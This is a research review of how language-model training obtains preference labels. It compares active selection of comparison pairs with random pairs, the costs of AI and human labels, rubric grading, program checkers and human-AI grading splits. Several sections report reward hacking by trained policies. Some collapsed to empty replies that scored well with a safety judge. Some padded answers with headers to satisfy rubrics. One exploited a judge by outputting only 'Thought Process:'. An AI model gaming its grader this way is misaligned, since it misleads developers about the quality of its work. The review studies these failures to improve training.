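Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection had no consistent advantage. They suggest that the current policy's responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well, and that a pretrained model needs only a little adjustment.

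### Does selection prevent collapse?

The large accuracy losses came from runs in which the policy collapsed. In one run with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. An empty reply contains nothing harmful, which may explain the high win rate under a safety judge. A Llama policy trained with DeBERTa answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election had not been rigged.

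Active selection seemed to protect Gemma 2B from collapse in the harmlessness tests. With random pairs, the model lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed. The loss with Beaver had a standard deviation of 15.9 points over three runs, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. If only one run collapsed, the difference is weak evidence that selection prevents collapse.

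The other results are mixed. Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar benefit in the harmlessness test with DeBERTa, but when the goal was following instructions, it was the actively trained policy that lost accuracy. With Skywork as the judge for that goal, both versions of Gemma 2B and Qwen3 1.7B lost more than nine points on average. Oh and colleagues think selection may reduce variation in fragile models but is too expensive to recommend as a default.

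They acknowledge that their result may not extend to models of 70 billion parameters or more. They tested only one active rule, and a rule that selects for diversity might have done better. They also did not include tasks such as coding or long reasoning.

### How both results can hold

Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold gain against offline training. Oh and colleagues found no gain over a random baseline, but that baseline used fresh responses from the current policy, so it already had the benefit of online collection. Online collection could save many labels even if choosing among the fresh responses added little.

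This cannot be the whole explanation, because Dwaracherla and colleagues found a tenfold gain from selection while the language model stayed fixed. The selection rules also differ. Double Thompson sampling and infomax use disagreement between reward functions to find where labels are lacking. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested does not estimate this. It selects pairs with a large predicted difference, and the policy may already be right about many of them. In an earlier trial by Shen and colleagues, D-optimality outperformed a similar large-difference rule.

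The prompt rule measures unpredictability by the total negative log-probability of a response, which tends to grow with length. Without a correction for length, the rule could favour prompts with long answers over prompts where the policy is unsure what people want.

Training with a separate reward model may also make a good label more useful. With a reward model, the policy can also learn from responses that nobody compared, whereas in online DPO it learns only from pairs the judge has seen. When Asghari and colleagues updated a policy without a reward model, it improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with their online method.

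ActiveDPO, which Lin and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, also selects comparisons for training a policy directly. Asghari and colleagues cite it as one of several papers that found this approach promising. They do not say whether they tried it, so we can't treat their negative result as a test of ActiveDPO.

Finally, the two trials differed in scale and variety. Asghari and colleagues drew on 200,000 prompts covering many subjects, while Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time. A broad collection is more likely to contain unusual prompts that get too few labels under random sampling. No trial has yet varied the rule, the training method and the range of prompts separately, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

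### The cost of choosing

Active selection takes extra computing time. In the trial by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs, about 20 times as long. Most of the extra time went to writing and scoring candidates that the judge never saw.

Other designs need those candidates anyway. Asghari and colleagues train the policy on some of the ungraded candidates even when they pick the pair at random, so choosing by disagreement adds only the work of training and running 100 small reward heads. Shen and colleagues retrained a small reward model on 10,000 labels in a few minutes, far less time than people would need to supply those labels.

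Careful selection saves money only if the labels it avoids would have cost more than the extra computing. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in wages for 5,000 labels. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had diminishing returns. If selection had made the computing 20 times as expensive, it would have added $475 in computing costs and saved at most $36 in wages.

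Labels for language models cost more. The Skywork team estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair for its annotators. At that rate, needing 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 would save $18,000 to $126,000. Selection makes the most financial sense where each judgment needs an expert, as in medicine.

### Simulated raters and real ones

The four language-model trials by Dwaracherla, Shen, Asghari, Oh and their colleagues all used models as raters. The Atari experiments used people, but the 2017 study showed them only pairs chosen by disagreement, and the 2018 study showed them only pairs chosen at random. So none of these trials compared selected pairs with random ones using human labels.

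Human labels can be less useful than simulated ones. In the 2017 Atari experiments, training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that raters made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated too many labels on the same stretch of play. On a few tasks human labels worked better than simulated ones, as in the racing game Enduro, where raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

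In three of their nine games, Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels gave clearly worse results than simulated labels based on the game's true reward. The human raters favoured clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The program then got stuck repeating those movements, because they earned it reward even though it made no progress in the game. The simulated labels did not favour such clips.

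The saving may also be smaller in working hours than in labels. A simulated rater takes about the same time to judge any pair, but a person can compare two near-identical short answers much faster than two detailed explanations, and infomax may select the explanations. If selected pairs took twice as long to judge, a tenfold saving in labels would be a fivefold saving in time. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as responses grow more complex. They propose that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation.

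## Can AI graders and automatic checks cover what people cannot?

Careful selection makes each human label more useful, but the developer still pays a person for every one. Software can now supply many of the labels. A language model can compare two responses or grade one against a checklist, and in mathematics and programming a short program can often check the result. Unlike people, these substitutes can grade every response that a policy samples during training, so their value depends on how often their grades are correct.

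### Labels from a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) means training on a model's judgments. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model compares responses using a list of written principles. Liu, Shi and Sun describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person would prefer one response over another with the probability that an AI grader would.

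Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of an AI label at less than one cent. The gap was smaller in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one, leaving out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI grader.

At one cent per response, an AI grader could score all 256,000 responses that InstructGPT's policy sampled during reinforcement learning for about $2,560. But even a hundred times as many labels would leave almost all possible responses ungraded.

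Liu, Shi and Sun report that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue. But adding AI labels to human ones does not always help. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a policy trained on both won 71% of its comparisons with a common baseline, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone.

Accuracy also varies with the task. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that a basic AI grader was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Labelling multiple-choice and mathematics problems in several stages raised overall accuracy by 9.75%. People who checked a sample of GPT-4's verdicts on whether responses were harmful judged about 88% of them correct.

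Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. Suppose response A is better than response B, and people pick A 60% of the time. With 1,000 votes, A is almost certain to win a majority. But if an AI grader overrates long answers and picks B, the longer response, 90% of the time, B is almost certain to win a majority of the grader's 1,000 votes even though it is worse.

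### Disputed labels in public datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked the labels in five public datasets that developers often use for DPO.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mixture of earlier datasets, including UltraFeedback |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | Scores from GPT-4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Working code against a copy with bugs inserted |
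| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | High-scoring pairs from several datasets |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | Scores from over 1,000 people |

A separate reward model scored both responses in each pair. In every dataset except the code one, it gave the preferred response the higher score only 70–80% of the time.

The other 20–30% of labels are disputed but not proven wrong. The human-labelled HelpSteer had about as many disputed labels as the AI-labelled UltraFeedback. The reward model had also trained on UltraFeedback, so it was not a fully independent check. However, some of UltraFeedback's preferences are clearly arbitrary, because GPT-4 gave both responses the same score.

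A training experiment suggests that the disputed labels are worse than the rest. When Djuhera and colleagues removed them from HelpSteer3, a newer human-labelled dataset, and trained two models on what was left, average benchmark scores rose by 0.72 and 0.37 points. Keeping only the pairs with large score gaps, whichever response had the higher score, lowered the averages by 1.08 and 0.67 points.

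### Grading against a rubric

A rubric breaks one overall judgment into many small ones. For each prompt, somebody writes a list of criteria, usually with the help of a language model, and an AI grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is

R = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One rubric can grade any number of responses to its prompt, but only on the points it lists. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the usual age for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation in children. Some criteria cover facts, such as a peak between ages 2 and 3. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", or two medical synonyms that each appear at least twice. A policy can learn to meet these wording criteria without getting better at medicine.

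Training against a rubric can fail because the grader misapplies it or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three frontier models then checked the results. When judging single criteria, these models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

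Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy's grader had marked as newly satisfied and measured the share that all three checking models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders mistakenly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or addressed a related topic instead of the specific point.

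Even correct marking did not make the responses better overall. When the three checking models used the rubric, they preferred the responses of the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

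Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on things a response should include and under 9% on errors or faults it should avoid. A rubric writer who can list the facts that belong in an answer still cannot list every way it could be misleading or bloated. The evidence is correlational, with only one training run per setting.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such failures by adding known biases to an AI grader and observing how a model learns to exploit them during training.

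### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tracked how rubric training goes wrong over time, then tried a simple remedy. They trained Qwen3 models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt (16 here) and rewards each according to how it compares with the group average. GPT-4o-mini supplied the proxy score. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, supplied a gold score for the policy's responses to new prompts. The medical test used 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians.

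With the 8-billion-parameter model, the medical gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

The remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing in the steps that leave that criterion out. Grading uses the same remaining criteria for all 16 responses to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. Testing uses the full rubric.

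The mathematics gives some support to this idea. If each criterion has a chance f of being absent, a response's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, whatever the lead consists of. The variance of the lead does depend on its source:

variance = f(1 − f) × sum of (criterion's weight × lead on that criterion)²

Suppose one response leads by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. With f at 50%, the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Broad improvement therefore earns a steadier reward, so a model should learn it more easily than a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

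The table gives average gold scores between steps 400 and 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, later average | Science, peak | Science, later average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria mostly slowed the decline and barely changed the peak. In science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, possibly because too few remained to define a good answer.

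Many rubrics state the same requirement twice, and the second copy can keep rewarding a trick when the first is dropped. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which raised the later average by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

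The medical gains may be no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers ran almost every setting only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped independently. Those two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and the run with no dropout averaged 23.2. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from one run per setting.

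### Rewarding only supported claims

A developer could instead reward one important quality and check it strictly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Refuse to Richness*. Their reward was 1 if every factual sentence in a response was supported by a supplied document or general knowledge, and 0 otherwise.

This reward favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with 16 claims earns the reward 44% of the time, and one with eight earns it 66% of the time. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, responses became sharply shorter within a few training steps.

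Wang and colleagues compared this reward with a rubric of the points that a good answer should cover, and with a mixture that gave 50% of the weight to support, 40% to the rubric and 10% to beating the starting model's answer. They also tested the policies on two kinds of task absent from training, CL-bench, which grades responses against task-specific checklists, and creative writing. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

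| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.4% | 45.9% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 49.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but lowered performance on both unfamiliar tasks. The drop was larger for the DeepSeek model, whose CL-bench score fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. The mixture improved all four measures for both models. Training on a rubric may give an advantage on CL-bench because that test also uses checklists, but Qwen3-4B's results followed the same order on the creative-writing test, which had no checklist. AI judges scored every test, so a shared bias toward fuller answers could explain part of the gain.

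### Checking the result with a program

When a program can check a task's result, it can replace the AI grader. It checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, or runs the policy's code through a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program can grade every possible response to a problem with one answer key, so the coverage ratio ρ for that prompt is effectively 1.

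An automatic check covers only what its program tests. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, and it does not measure whether the explanation is clear or tactful. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement captures the original problem.

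Programs also make mistakes on the tasks they are built to check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors. When answer checkers err, they mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". In one audit, four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Software tests more often err by accepting wrong answers. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, an attacker who could keep trying found an incorrect fix that passed the tests.

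Gupta and Joshi explain how random errors affect training. If the checker accepts a share FP of wrong responses and rejects a share FN of correct ones, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong responses shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − FP − FN

On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, was 0.90. A language model grading the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J was 0.50. As long as J is positive, random errors mainly slow learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so a positive J does not guarantee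 that a model will learn.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger do far more harm. When researchers altered a checker to accept any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the policy gained too little from it. A checker's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether training will succeed.

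### Does judging generalise better than generating?

An AI grader is itself a model trained on a limited set of texts and judgments, so there are kinds of responses on which nobody has checked its grades. Replacing people with an AI grader may only move the coverage problem to the new grader.

The usual reply is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some work, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. So a judge could be reliable on answers far beyond those it learned from, including ones it could not have written. Zhou and Li's results modestly support this, because a separate reward model ranked unfamiliar pairs of answers more accurately than a DPO policy from the same series.

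The advantage depends on having something to check against. Without a reference, a grader judging a medical answer needs much the same knowledge as the model that wrote it. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers caught by a grader with no answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. The grader also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. So its judgment was worst on hard problems, where people would most want to hand over the grading.

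Training also leads a policy to exploit the judge's mistakes, including ones that no sensible answer would expose. Gupta and Joshi describe tests that submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as the answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty answers, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. After one policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into blank responses.

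A person would reject a blank answer at once, so these errors are failures of generalisation, not hard cases. Developers can fix them fairly easily once they have seen them. Mistakes that look like good answers are harder to find, and consulting more judges helps less than their number suggests. In one of the surveyed studies, nine frontier judges provided only about as much independent information as two. By the standard formula for correlated votes, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

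AI judges can best cover what people cannot when they have an answer key, a document or a specific criterion to check against. For open-ended quality, a better judge delays and reduces the exploitation, as Mahmoud and colleagues found, but the developer still needs some human judgments to find out where the judge fails.

### Using people where they add most

Human raters can make each judgment more informative by grading the steps of a solution separately. If the third step of a proof is wrong and nothing later can repair it, marking that step wrong rules out every response that continues from it. With 100 tokens left and a branching factor of 1.2, that is about 80 million responses. Step labels also show where a failed solution went wrong.

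People can grade only a small share of all reasoning steps, so developers train a process reward model to score the rest. People also make mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a public collection of human step grades, are wrong. A policy can exploit a process reward model like any other reward model. In one experiment, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers reworded the responses. In another, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%.

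Another option is to have an AI grade most cases and send people the ones it is unsure about. If people provide 10% of the labels at $1 each and an AI provides the rest at one cent each, 100,000 labels cost about $10,900 instead of $100,000. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this approach on fact-checking AI-written text and found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone.

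The gain depends on people being right where the AI is wrong, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also stresses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how often this happens over a wider range of work. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect division of labour could add only 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Simply combining the two sets of judgments added 0.4 points. If developers send people only the cases where the AI is uncertain, people will never see its confident mistakes. To find those, developers also have to send people some cases at random.

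People can also check an AI's work instead of judging from scratch, as Asghari and colleagues propose for responses too complex to compare unaided. Jain and colleagues found that an AI assistant made raters more accurate at checking facts, but that raters relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Lai and colleagues found that reward models often gave unsound reasons for correct verdicts. Raters would therefore discard many correct verdicts if they rejected every one with an unsound reason, but would let the AI's errors through if they accepted any plausible reason.
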